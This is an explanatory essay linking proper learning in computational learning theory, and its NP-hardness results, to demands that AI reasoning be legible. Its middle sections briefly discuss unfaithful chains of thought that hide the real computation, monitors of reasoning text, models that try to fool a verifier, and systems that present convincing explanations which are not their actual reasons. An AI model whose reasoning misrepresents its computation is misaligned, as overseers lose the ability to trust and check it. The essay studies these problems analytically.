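# Does Demanding Legible AI Reasoning Cost What Proper Learning Costs?

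## Proper learning, improper learning and legible reasoning

Proper learning is a notion from computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what algorithms can learn from limited examples and computing time. A proper learner must give its answer in a prescribed form, such as a short list of rules, while an improper learner may give any answer that predicts well. For some problems, an improper learner can finish quickly, but most experts believe no computer can find an answer in the prescribed form in reasonable time. This is true even when that form is as simple as three AND-clauses joined by OR.

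People who build and oversee AI systems now ask for something that looks similar. They want a model to reason in writing that a person can follow, to have few enough working parts for a person to trace, or to be reducible to a set of rules, so that a reader can check how the model got its answer. Such a requirement is a legibility demand, and it also restricts form. Since the 1980s, learning theory has had most of the terms needed to ask precisely whether it also makes the answer harder to find.

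### Learning from examples

The standard framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. This account follows Servedio's *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025).

Every object the learner may meet is a string of n yes-or-no attributes: say, the n facts that a bank records about a loan applicant. An unknown function f, the target, labels each object 1 or 0. Objects turn up at random according to a probability distribution D, which the learner does not know and which may be anything at all. The learner sees m objects with their labels, computes for a while, and outputs a hypothesis h, its guess at f. The error of h is the chance that it gets a fresh object wrong:

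error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

For any small ε and δ the user picks, a PAC learner must bring this error down to ε or less with probability at least 1 − δ. The tolerance ε is needed because rare objects may never appear in the sample, and the confidence parameter δ is needed because the sample may, by bad luck, look nothing like the population.

Theorists then measure the learner by how many examples it needs and how long it runs. They call it efficient if both grow no faster than a polynomial in n and 1/ε. When n = 100, the polynomial n² is 10,000, while the exponential 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

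The two quantities can come apart, and much of what follows depends on that. Suppose the bank's rule is a single AND, such as "employed AND not in arrears". Over 20 attributes there are 3²⁰ such rules, about 3.5 billion, since each attribute can appear as it is, appear negated or stay out. A standard bound covers any finite set H of candidate rules that includes the true one: a candidate that fits all m examples is good enough, with the required confidence, once

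m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that comes to 532 examples. Finding a rule that fits them is also easy. The learner starts with the AND of all attributes and their negations, then removes any that a positive example contradicts.

Richer sets of rules can still be learned from relatively few examples, but finding a rule that fits those examples may take much longer. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, but the obvious way to find one that fits is to try them one after another. Servedio's extreme case is the set of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which a learner with exponential time can learn from a polynomial number of examples.

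### Four ways to write a rule, and two kinds of learner

No learner can learn a completely arbitrary f, so the framework assumes that f comes from a known set of functions, the concept class. The learner chooses its answer from a set called the hypothesis class. Theorists usually describe both classes by the form in which their functions are written. Four such forms are relevant here, and each can express the rule "at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true".

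| Form | Structure | "At least two of three" |
|---|---|---|
| DNF (disjunctive normal form) | An OR of ANDs; each AND is a term | (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₁ AND x₃) OR (x₂ AND x₃) |
| CNF (conjunctive normal form) | An AND of ORs; each OR is a clause | (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₁ OR x₃) AND (x₂ OR x₃) |
| Decision tree | One question at a time, with an answer at the end of each path | Ask x₁. If true, ask x₂: if that is true answer 1, otherwise answer with x₃. If x₁ is false, ask x₂: if that is false answer 0, otherwise answer with x₃ |
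| Linear threshold | A weighted sum compared with a cutoff | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2 |

With three variables, the choice of form doesn't matter. With 21 variables and the rule "at least 11 are true", the threshold still fits on one line, but the shortest DNF has 352,716 terms, one for every set of 11 variables. A form that is compact for one function can be impractically long for another, so requiring a short DNF restricts what the learner can express.

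Servedio calls a learner proper when every hypothesis it can output represents a function in the concept class. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) uses the same definition and calls every other learner improper. If the bank's true rule is a DNF with three terms, a proper learner has to output a DNF with three terms. An improper learner may output a CNF, a threshold over thousands of derived attributes, or a neural network. For AI, the useful sense of "proper" is slightly looser. The learner must output a hypothesis in some prescribed form, whether or not the true rule has that form.

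Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, lets an improper learner output any predictor that a computer can evaluate efficiently, as long as it competes with the best member of the class. Servedio includes the efficiency requirement in the definition of running time, so a learner runs in time t only if its hypothesis also takes at most time t to evaluate. Without this requirement, a learner could output the raw examples with an instruction to search for a rule that fits them whenever a prediction is needed, which would postpone all the work of learning until then.

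*From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013) notes that the extra freedom makes improper learners potentially more powerful. The freedom also makes it harder to prove that learning is hard. The usual proof shows that it is hard to tell whether any rule of the prescribed form fits a given sample. This doesn't rule out improper learning, because an improper learner may find some other function that fits the sample even when no rule of the prescribed form does. To show that a class is hard to learn whatever form the answer takes, theorists need stronger assumptions, typically from cryptography.

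### What NP-hard means, and how far to trust it

The hardness results for prescribed forms mostly rest on NP-hardness. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One problem in NP is deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring countries differ. A proposed colouring is quick to check, but nobody knows a method for finding one that stays fast on every large map. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

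In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the main reason to take such results seriously. Map colouring, finding 300 mutual friends on Facebook, satisfying a Boolean formula and tens of thousands of other problems either all have fast algorithms or none do. People in many fields have wanted a fast algorithm for one or another of these problems for half a century. No one has found one, although a fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for all.

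Servedio notes that if P equalled NP, every reasonable concept class would have a fast proper learner. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, so any theorem that a reasonable class has no such learner must assume at least that. Many of the theorems assume RP ≠ NP instead. RP is the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with errors on one side only. The algorithm never answers yes wrongly, and when the right answer is yes, it gives that answer at least half the time. Twenty repetitions cut the chance of a miss below one in a million. The theorems use RP because a PAC learner works from random examples, so a learner that could solve an NP-hard problem would yield a randomized algorithm for it, contradicting RP ≠ NP. Every problem in P is also in RP, so this assumption is formally at least as strong as P ≠ NP.

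All of this still stands after the results AI systems produced in the autumn of 2026, although one of them refuted a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for CNF formulas with three literals per clause, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it. Theorems that rest on the hypothesis have lost their premise, but those that rest on RP ≠ NP have not, because an algorithm can beat exponential time and still be far from polynomial. The practical effect is nil in any case. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that OpenAI's algorithm for the same problem amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

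Most computer scientists still believe that P ≠ NP, according to Basu and Sabin (2026) in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. In November, Anthropic settled the algebraic version of the question with the expected answer, VP ≠ VNP (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). The main disagreement is about when a proof that P ≠ NP will arrive. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, feels that one "is not far", while Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime, from a human or a machine.

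A more important caveat for judging a practical demand is that NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves an NP-hard problem quickly on every input, but the inputs at hand may still be easy. Fortnow says on the Computational Complexity blog that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers and neural networks do fine on the problems people care about.

### Three legible forms

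Most of today's large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists. In each layer, a step called attention lets each position use the numbers at earlier positions, and a second step transforms the numbers at each position separately. Training sets the network's weights, which govern both steps. The numbers that pass through the network on a particular run are its activations. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The number of layers is usually fixed, so the model can take only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces each token.

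A chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its answer. Given 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then answer 408. Each token it writes becomes input for computing the next, so writing more text lets the model take more sequential steps than its layers allow in a single pass. Because the model computes with this text, reading it can show how the model reasons. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A readable chain of thought can still be unfaithful, since the activations may carry reasoning that the model never writes down.

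A circuit is a set of units in a network, together with the connections between them, that does one identifiable job. In an ordinary network, so many units feed into so many others that tracing a circuit by hand is very hard. Researchers can instead train a weight-sparse model, in which nearly all the weights are zero, and hope that its circuits are small enough to draw on a sheet of paper.

A rule set is a list of if-then statements. A DNF is a rule set in which each term is a condition for answering yes, and a decision tree is a rule set with one rule for each path. Of the three forms, the rule set is the closest to learning theory, because the demanded form is the hypothesis class.

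### Four things that "more expensive" can mean

When somebody says that legibility is expensive, they may mean any of four things.

Search cost is the extra computation needed to find a model of the required form. NP-hardness results about proper learning concern only search cost.

Data cost, the extra number of examples needed, can move in the opposite direction from search cost. Zhao describes improper learning as a trade-off in which a larger hypothesis class is easier to search but requires more examples. The larger class increases ln|H| in the bound above. By the same bound, requiring a strict form can reduce the number of examples needed, as long as the true rule has that form.

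Capability cost is the performance that a learner cannot reach even with unlimited search and data. In Zhao's notation it appears in OPT, the lowest error that any member of a class achieves. Suppose the true rule is "at least two of three", all eight inputs are equally likely, and the demanded form is a single AND. The best possible AND is wrong on two of the eight inputs, so the learner's error cannot fall below 25%, however much computation it uses.

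Running cost is the extra computation each time somebody uses the model. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before a ten-token answer produces about a hundred times as many tokens as one that answers straight away. A developer incurs the search cost once and can spread it over every later use, but the running cost recurs with each question. A demand that raises the search cost may therefore be prohibitive for a model with a few hundred users but trivial for one with a hundred million. The reverse may be true if it raises the running cost.

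## State what form is demanded, what it restricts and how the cost is measured

What a demand restricts determines which of these four costs it can raise. The bank's regulator, for example, could require the scoring model to be a list of at most ten rules. It could instead allow a language model if it writes readable reasoning before each decision. Or it could leave the model unrestricted and require the bank to send every rejected applicant a list of reasons. People call all three "explainable AI", but they pose different problems for whoever has to comply.

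A demand on the model itself restricts the hypothesis class. If L is the set of models that count as legible, the problem is to

choose h from L to minimise error(h).

This is proper learning, with L as the prescribed form. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) generalise it by minimising the average loss plus C times a penalty for being hard to interpret, and they may also impose a strict limit. If the penalty is the number of rules, C sets how much accuracy the bank would give up to remove one rule. They note that some constraints make the problem computationally hard.

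A demand on the route to the answer leaves the network free. Suppose a model with weights θ reads an application x, writes a text t and then gives an answer a. If R is the set of readable texts, the problem is to

choose any θ to minimise Pr[a ≠ f(x)], subject to t being in R.

The weights can take any values, so the network itself stays as hard to read as before, and the text may still be unfaithful.

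A demand for a separate explanation applies only after training. The model h already exists, and the problem is to

choose e from L to minimise Pr[e(x) ≠ h(x)].

The target is now h rather than the true rule, so a good explanation also copies the model's mistakes. Even a perfect match would show only that e and h give the same answers, not that they reach them in the same way. Rudin and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts who will reoffend and influences bail, parole and sentencing in the United States. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model in which race was an important variable, and mistakenly assumed that race was important to COMPAS itself.

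| Demand | Search cost | Data cost | Capability cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the model | Can rise steeply | Can fall if the true rule has the form | Rises if no good model has the form | Often falls, since a short rule list is quick to evaluate |
| On the route | Can rise, since training must satisfy two aims | Rises if training needs examples of readable reasoning | Rises if readable text cannot carry the reasoning | Rises with every extra token |
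| For an explanation | Adds a second search after training | Adds no labelling, since h supplies the labels | None, unless people act on e in place of h | Rises if each decision needs a new explanation |

### Readable, complete, checkable and faithful

A regulator who asks for readable reasoning usually wants it to be complete as well. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separates two properties of a chain of thought. Legibility, in the paper's narrow sense, is whether a person can follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. A language model scores each from 0 to 4.

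The scoring guide includes several answers to a question about the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs 3 and 4. A full derivation in German, when the question was in English, scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A text that only computes the square root of 25 scores 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it doesn't explain where the 25 came from. On hard questions that they had answered correctly, five reasoning models from 2025 averaged at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage.

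Neither score measures faithfulness. In another of the triangle examples, the model derives 5 in its reasoning text, then abandons that result, applies an imaginary law of triangles and ends at 2.92. It still answers 5, and the text gets full marks on both scales. Emmons and colleagues intend this, because they want to know whether a reader can find the necessary reasoning in the text. They say that measuring faithfulness directly would require interpreting the network's internal computation.

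*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines checkability for a model that writes solutions and a verifier that accepts or rejects them. The model must always write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier must reject every incorrect solution that any model of the same kind could write, including a model that is trying to fool it. The second condition makes checkability much stronger than readability, because it covers the most misleading text a model could produce as well as the text at hand. But checkability doesn't depend on how the model found the solution, so a proof that a student copied is just as checkable as the same proof from the student who discovered it.

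*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) cites Barez and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, which has three parts: procedural soundness, causal relevance and completeness. Causal relevance, meaning that the written steps influenced the answer, is hard to judge from the text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured it by restarting a model many times from each step of its reasoning and recording how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, a remark about checking the setup made no difference, but a similar-sounding remark about a point's coordinates uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to about 94%. Language models that saw only the text picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best achievable score.

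Each of these requirements changes the optimisation problem. Readability restricts only the text t. Coverage ties t to the answer and to the reader's expertise. Checkability adds a condition for every wrong solution a model might write. Faithfulness ties t to the weights θ, so it restricts the network as well.

Adding a requirement can also lower accuracy because the training method handles it badly. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model when other models, given the first part of its reasoning, reached the same answer. They measured faithfulness by planting hints in questions and counting how often the model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. For Qwen3-14B, this training raised faithfulness by 4.1 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 3.2. Adding a reward for correct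 answers to the same objective left the model worse than the original on both measures. When they instead taught correctness in a separate step that adjusted only the final answers, faithfulness rose by 2.5 points and accuracy by 1.8.

Much of the original loss therefore probably arose because the simpler methods failed to find a model that beat the original on both measures, even though one existed. Some capability may still be lost, since training for correctness alone gave about one point more accuracy than the combined method.

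Someone who only wants to catch misbehaviour may not need faithfulness. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. A text can support that prediction without reflecting everything that happened inside the network. A faithful text can also fail to support it, for example if it is in French and the monitor can't read French.

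### Where the analogy with proper learning strains

As the French example suggests, what counts as legible depends on the reader, whereas in learning theory the theorist fixes the hypothesis class before learning starts. Emmons and colleagues point out that the scoring model's ability determines which steps a text can skip and still get full marks for coverage. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the reader part of the measure by giving a weaker model the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning and testing whether the weaker model can continue it successfully.

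The set L can also grow. An auditor who can follow ten rules unaided might manage 500 with software that finds overlaps and contradictions. The demand can then become easier to meet without any change to the model or the training algorithm. This limits how far a hardness theorem applies to a practical demand, because a proof that short DNFs are hard to find doesn't carry over to the larger class that a better-equipped reader would accept.

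L also varies by subject. Rudin and colleagues observe that people usually want a model of tabular data to use few variables, but using only a few pixels would not make an image classifier easier to understand.

The standard theorems about proper learning also assume that the true rule belongs to the class. Some member of the class then has zero error, so the capability cost is zero by assumption and the only difficulty is finding that member. Nobody can assume that the class contains the true rule for medical images or positions in a board game. A real demand may therefore have a capability cost as well as the search cost that the theorems describe.

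### Two views of how much legibility should cost

One reason to expect that demanding legibility will reduce capability only slightly is that, for many problems, a great many different models have almost the same error. Statisticians call these models a Rashomon set. The larger the set, the more likely it is that at least one model in it is legible, and a penalty during training might steer the search towards that model with little loss of performance.

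Rudin and colleagues say there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They report that COMPAS can require over 130 variables but seems no more accurate than a very small decision tree that uses only a couple. They add that a legible model helps its users find errors in the data, and that the model may end up more accurate once users fix those errors.

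This argument has two gaps. Even if many models perform well, none of them may be legible, since they may all share whatever makes them hard to read. For example, neural networks often perform well even when training confines their weights to a small random subspace. This suggests that good networks are plentiful, but the restriction doesn't make them easier for a person to understand. The argument also addresses only whether a legible model exists. If finding one is NP-hard, it could take a prohibitive amount of computation even if the legible model would be just as capable.

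Kulveit (2022), in *Limits to Legibility*, argues that expertise often consists of judgement that nobody can spell out. Kulveit's example is AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that combines a tree search with a neural network. The search is easy to present because each line of argument is a sequence of board positions. But the network's estimate of how promising a position is depends on a huge number of past games, and it contributes more to the strength of play than the search does.

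Kulveit expects a strict demand for reasons to do harm in several ways. AlphaGo could search for a few continuations that happen to agree with its network's estimate and present them as the explanation. These might convince an observer, but they would not be why the network gave that estimate. If the program spent more of its computation on search and less on the network, it would play worse. And someone who refuted a weak explanation might also reject a sound judgement. Kulveit proposes instead to accept the opaque judgement and ask about its origins and track record, such as how many similar cases it draws on and how often it has been right.

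This argument rests on analogy and introspection, without measurements. AlphaGo's judgement might have a compact, readable equivalent that nobody has found. The two views also conflict less than they seem to. The optimistic one is strongest for tables in which every column means something on its own, such as income or age, while Kulveit's applies best to skills that draw on vast experience. Rudin and colleagues extend their claim to images, but for images they change the standard to networks that compare an image with past cases or show their intermediate steps visually. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much of the computation may stay opaque.

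### Searching directly for a readable hypothesis

Imitative generalisation is Paul Christiano's proposal to make human understanding part of the search. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some in the new, unlabelled photographs stand on grass. An ordinary network may learn that white pixels in the bottom half mean "husky", because this fits the labelled photographs perfectly.

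The proposal is to search instead for a set of written instructions, z, that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the labelled photographs x and their labels y. Prior(z) is how plausible people find the instructions, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person following them would give to label y. Since people can't judge every candidate, two models learn to predict their judgements. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and the rule about white pixels fit the labels equally well, but people find the first more plausible, so it gets the higher score. People then use the winning instructions to label some of the new photographs, and another model learns from those labels to handle the rest.

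This is close to proper learning with a class of hypotheses that people can use, and it runs into the same difficulties. Searching through long texts is hard because text provides no gradient, the signal that ordinary training uses to adjust each weight. Text may also be a poor medium for the knowledge. Barnes doubts that written instructions could efficiently convey everything a vision model has learned, and is even less sure that they could do so for protein folding.

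Barnes therefore suggests letting z be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. Training could use gradients to adjust the weights, and low-level parts such as edge detectors could remain black boxes. But the notes might be wrong. Labelling a snow detector as a husky detector would fit the training photographs just as well, so the method relies on people noticing that ears, coat and tail have no effect on the detector's output. Both this proposal and attempts to translate a network after training leave open whether every network has a form that people can understand.

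### Measuring the cost

There are two common ways to report the cost of meeting a demand with a given method. Both compare a system that meets the demand with one that doesn't. The first gives both systems the same amount of computation and compares their performance. The second fixes the performance and compares how much computation each system needs.

Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, describes two ways to quantify the performance a model loses to a safety measure. The usual one is the drop in benchmark score. Leike prefers to measure the extra computation the model needs per use to regain that performance. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, this tax is 100%. Leike counts development costs, such as researchers' time and human feedback, separately.

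OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses "monitorability tax" for both extra computation and lost capability. It describes replacing a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one that reasons for longer and is easier to monitor. In that case, the tax is the extra computation needed for comparable capability. Elsewhere in the paper, it is a small loss of capability.

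An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two figures can be. An unrestricted model and a legible one answer the same test questions with different amounts of computation per question:

| Computation per question (invented) | Unrestricted model | Legible model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 80% | 76% |
| 3 units | 84% | 80% |
| 9 units | 88% | 84% |

The effect of legibility could be reported as a loss of four percentage points, since accuracy falls from 80% to 76% at equal computation, or as a tripling of computation, since the legible model needs three units to reach 80%. Both are correct. They sound so different because each tripling of computation adds only four points here. To close the same gap, the legible model would need about 1.4 times the computation if each tripling added 12 points, and 81 times if each added one point.

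The legible model might also level off at 78%. No amount of computation would then bring it to 80%, so there would be no multiplier to report. That would be a capability cost. Comparing the models at only one unit of computation would not show whether more computation could close the gap, so a useful report gives results at several levels.

A multiplier measured at one scale may not hold at another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) estimates the value of an improvement by finding a smaller model with the improvement that performs at least as well as a larger model without it, then comparing the computation used to train each. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lets this multiplier vary with the amount of computation, because some improvements are worth more at larger scales. The effect of a legibility demand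 could also vary with scale, so a tripling measured on a small model is weak evidence about a much larger one.

"Three times the compute" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to training the model or to running it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training takes 10 million units of compute and answering each question takes one. Tripling the training compute adds 20 million units once, while tripling the running compute adds two units per question. The two increases are equal at 10 million questions. At one million questions, tripling the training compute adds ten times as much as tripling the running compute, and at 100 million it adds a tenth as much.

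## What is proved about the computing cost of a fixed form

The firmest results in learning theory about fixed forms concern the computation needed to find a rule. In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988), Pitt and Valiant proved that, unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every 3-term DNF if it must answer with a 3-term DNF. They also showed that a learner allowed to answer with a CNF can learn the same rules in polynomial time. These results are the standard example of how requiring a particular form can make learning computationally harder. How far they apply to a real demand for legible AI reasoning depends on the details of the proof.

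### Turning a graph into a sample

The proof shows that a fast proper learner would also solve an NP-hard colouring problem. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, and lines, called edges, that each join two vertices. A 3-colouring gives every vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Map colouring is a special case in which each country is a vertex and each shared border is an edge.

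Juba and Lu (2015), in *Lecture 5*, give the version of the proof for ordinary graphs. Take a graph with n vertices and build a sample over n attributes, one per vertex:

- For each vertex i, add a positive example in which xᵢ is 0 and every other attribute is 1.
- For each edge between i and j, add a negative example in which xᵢ and xⱼ are 0 and every other attribute is 1.

Some 3-term DNF fits this whole sample exactly when the graph has a 3-colouring.

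To see why, suppose first that the graph has a proper colouring in red, green and blue. Let the red term be the AND of all attributes whose vertices are not red, and build the green and blue terms in the same way. In the example for a red vertex, the only 0 is at an attribute that the red term leaves out, so the red term is true and the DNF correctly answers 1. In the example for an edge, a term is true only if it leaves out both ends of the edge, which requires both ends to have that term's colour. The two ends of an edge have different colours, so every term is false and the DNF correctly answers 0.

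Suppose that some 3-term DNF fits the sample. Every vertex example makes at least one term true, so colour each vertex by the first term that its example makes true. Suppose an edge joins two vertices i and j of the same colour, and let T be their shared term. T is true on the example for i, where xᵢ is 0, so T does not contain xᵢ. T is also true on the example for j, where xᵢ is 1, so T does not contain NOT xᵢ. T therefore does not depend on xᵢ. The example for the edge differs from the example for j only in xᵢ, so T is true there as well, and the DNF wrongly outputs 1. This contradicts the assumption that the DNF fits the sample, so the colouring is proper.

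Take a graph with four vertices and edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4. One colouring makes vertices 1 and 4 red, vertex 2 green and vertex 3 blue. It gives these terms:

| Example | x₁x₂x₃x₄ | Label | Red: x₂ AND x₃ | Green: x₁ AND x₃ AND x₄ | Blue: x₁ AND x₂ AND x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | 0111 | 1 | true | false | false |
| Vertex 2 | 1011 | 1 | false | true | false |
| Vertex 3 | 1101 | 1 | false | false | true |
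| Vertex 4 | 1110 | 1 | true | false | false |
| Edge 1–2 | 0011 | 0 | false | false | false |
| Edge 1–3 | 0101 | 0 | false | false | false |
| Edge 2–3 | 1001 | 0 | false | false | false |
| Edge 3–4 | 1100 | 0 | false | false | false |

Adding edges 1–4 and 2–4 joins every pair of vertices, so the graph needs four colours. A 3-term DNF that accepts all four positive examples must have a term that accepts two of them. That term also accepts the negative example for the edge between their vertices, so no 3-term DNF fits all ten examples.

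A proper learner can now serve as a test for 3-colouring. Let the distribution D pick each of the N examples with equal probability, and set the tolerance ε below 1/N. A mistake on one example would exceed the tolerance, so a successful learner must fit them all. The test runs the learner and checks whether its answer fits every example. If the graph has a 3-colouring, the learner finds a fitting DNF with high probability. If it has none, no fitting DNF exists, so the test never wrongly reports a colouring. These are the conditions for membership of RP. Since 3-colouring is NP-complete, a polynomial-time proper learner would put all of NP in RP.

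A single AND is easy to learn, but the problem becomes hard at two terms. Colouring a graph with two colours is easy, so for the two-term case Pitt and Valiant use the harder problem of colouring the members of a set with two colours so that no group on a given list is all one colour. These groups may have three or more members.

### The same rule in a longer form

Suppose the bank's true rule is "(employed AND not in arrears) OR (homeowner AND over 30) OR has a guarantor". An applicant satisfies it exactly when four clauses all hold:

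- employed OR homeowner OR has a guarantor
- employed OR over 30 OR has a guarantor
- not in arrears OR homeowner OR has a guarantor
- not in arrears OR over 30 OR has a guarantor

Any 3-term DNF can be rewritten as a 3-CNF, a CNF with at most three literals per clause, where a literal is an attribute or its negation. Each clause takes one literal from each term of the DNF.

A learner can use this by treating every possible clause as a new attribute. With 100 original attributes, there are a manageable 1,313,600 clauses of up to three literals. The bank's rule is a single AND of these new attributes, so the learner can apply the elimination method for single ANDs, striking out each clause that some positive example makes false. The true rule's own clauses always survive, so the learner never accepts an applicant whom the true rule rejects. It may reject some applicants whom the true rule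 accepts, because it has not yet struck out every surplus clause, but such mistakes become rare with enough examples.

No 3-term DNF fits the examples built from the four-vertex graph with all six edges. Of the 64 possible clauses, 22 are true of every positive example, and together they say that no two attributes are both 0. This rule fits all ten examples. It would also fit the sample built from any other graph, colourable or not, because every positive example has one 0 and every negative example has two. Finding the rule therefore doesn't show whether a graph is colourable, so the hardness proof no longer applies. Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* uses the two-term case to illustrate that a class can be hard to learn in one form and easy in another.

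The CNF is still a set of rules, and a person can read any one of its clauses, but its length is a problem because three terms of ten literals each can turn into 1,000 clauses. The method also becomes impractical as the number of terms grows, because a k-term DNF needs clauses of up to k literals. The number of possible clauses is polynomial in the number of attributes when k is fixed, but for ten terms over 100 attributes it is about 18 quadrillion, which is too many for any bank to process.

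Pitt and Valiant found a similar contrast for checklists, which are rules of the form "at least 5 of these 12 features are present". Learning a checklist is NP-hard if the learner must also output a checklist, where each feature counts once or not at all. If the learner may give the features any weights, it can find a rule of that kind, called a linear threshold, in polynomial time. Unequal weights make a rule a little harder to use, but most people would still call it legible.

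### What later theorems let the learner output

Allowing the learner a few more terms may not avoid the hardness in the 1988 theorem. Pitt and Valiant showed that, for k of four or more, learning a k-term DNF remains hard even when the answer may have up to 2k − 3 terms. For example, if ten terms suffice, finding a DNF with 17 is still hard. Alekhnovich, Braverman and colleagues (2007) widened this margin a great deal in *The Complexity of Properly Learning Simple Concept Classes*. They combined the same reduction with a newer theorem about approximate colouring and concluded that two-term DNFs are hard to learn with k-term DNFs for any constant k.

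They also removed the fixed limit on size. Learning DNFs of polynomial size remains hard even if the learner may answer with an OR of linear thresholds, which is more expressive than a DNF, and even if that answer may be larger than the true rule by any polynomial factor. The proof uses a distribution with far more examples than the learner has time to look at, so the learner cannot succeed by writing one term for each positive example it has seen.

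Settling for lower accuracy doesn't always help either. The original reduction needs a learner that makes no mistakes on the sample, but Servedio reports a 2008 theorem that applies even to learners only slightly better than guessing. For any constant k, learning two-term DNFs with k-term DNFs is hard even to accuracy 1/2 + 1/k. With k = 100, this means that two terms may fit the data perfectly while no fast algorithm can reliably find a 100-term DNF that is right 51% of the time. A learner that may use a CNF can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

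The best-known result of this kind about neural networks is from Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*. Each of the two hidden nodes computes a linear threshold, and the third node combines their outputs. If the third node computes an AND, the network accepts the points on the correct side of both boundaries, which form an intersection of two halfspaces. Blum and Rivest proved that learning such an intersection is hard when the answer must also be an intersection of two halfspaces. Alekhnovich and colleagues extended this to answers with any constant number of halfspaces.

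Their proof again uses colouring but labels the examples differently. The all-zero example is positive. Each vertex has a negative example with a single 1, and each group of three vertices that must not all share a colour has a positive example with three 1s. Colour each vertex according to the first halfspace that rejects its example. Suppose all three vertices in a group got the same colour, and let θ be that halfspace's cutoff. The halfspace accepts the all-zero example, so θ is at most 0. It rejects the three vertices' examples, so each vertex's weight is below θ. The sum of the three weights is then also below θ, so the halfspace rejects the group's example, even though that example is positive. A network that fits the sample therefore yields a proper colouring.

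All these theorems assume that some rule in the class fits the data perfectly. Real labels contain mistakes, so a perfect rule may not exist. Agnostic learning is the task of doing nearly as well as the best rule in the class when none is perfect, and it is hard even for a single linear threshold. Servedio reports that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a linear threshold that classifies 51% of a set of examples correctly, even when one exists that classifies 99% correctly.

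| True rule | Form the answer may take | The result holds unless |
|---|---|---|
| k-term DNF, k ≥ 2 (Pitt and Valiant) | k-term DNF, or up to 2k − 3 terms if k ≥ 4 | RP = NP |
| Checklist with weights 0 and 1 (Pitt and Valiant) | Checklist | RP = NP |
| Two-term DNF (Alekhnovich and colleagues) | DNF with any constant number of terms | RP = NP |
| DNF of polynomial size (Alekhnovich and colleagues) | OR of linear thresholds, of any polynomial size | RP = NP |
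| Intersection of two halfspaces (Alekhnovich and colleagues) | Intersection of any constant number of halfspaces | RP = NP |
| Decision tree of size s (Alekhnovich and colleagues) | Decision tree of size up to sᵏ, for any constant k | A randomized algorithm solves SAT in time 2^(n^λ) for some λ < 1 |
| Linear threshold that fits almost all examples (Servedio) | Linear threshold that fits slightly over half | P = NP |

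The assumption for decision trees is stronger than the others and resembles the exponential time hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in 2026. An algorithm that runs in time 2^o(n) is enough to refute that hypothesis, but it does not necessarily refute the decision tree assumption. A running time of 2^(n/log n), for example, would be too slow.

### When the learner may ask questions

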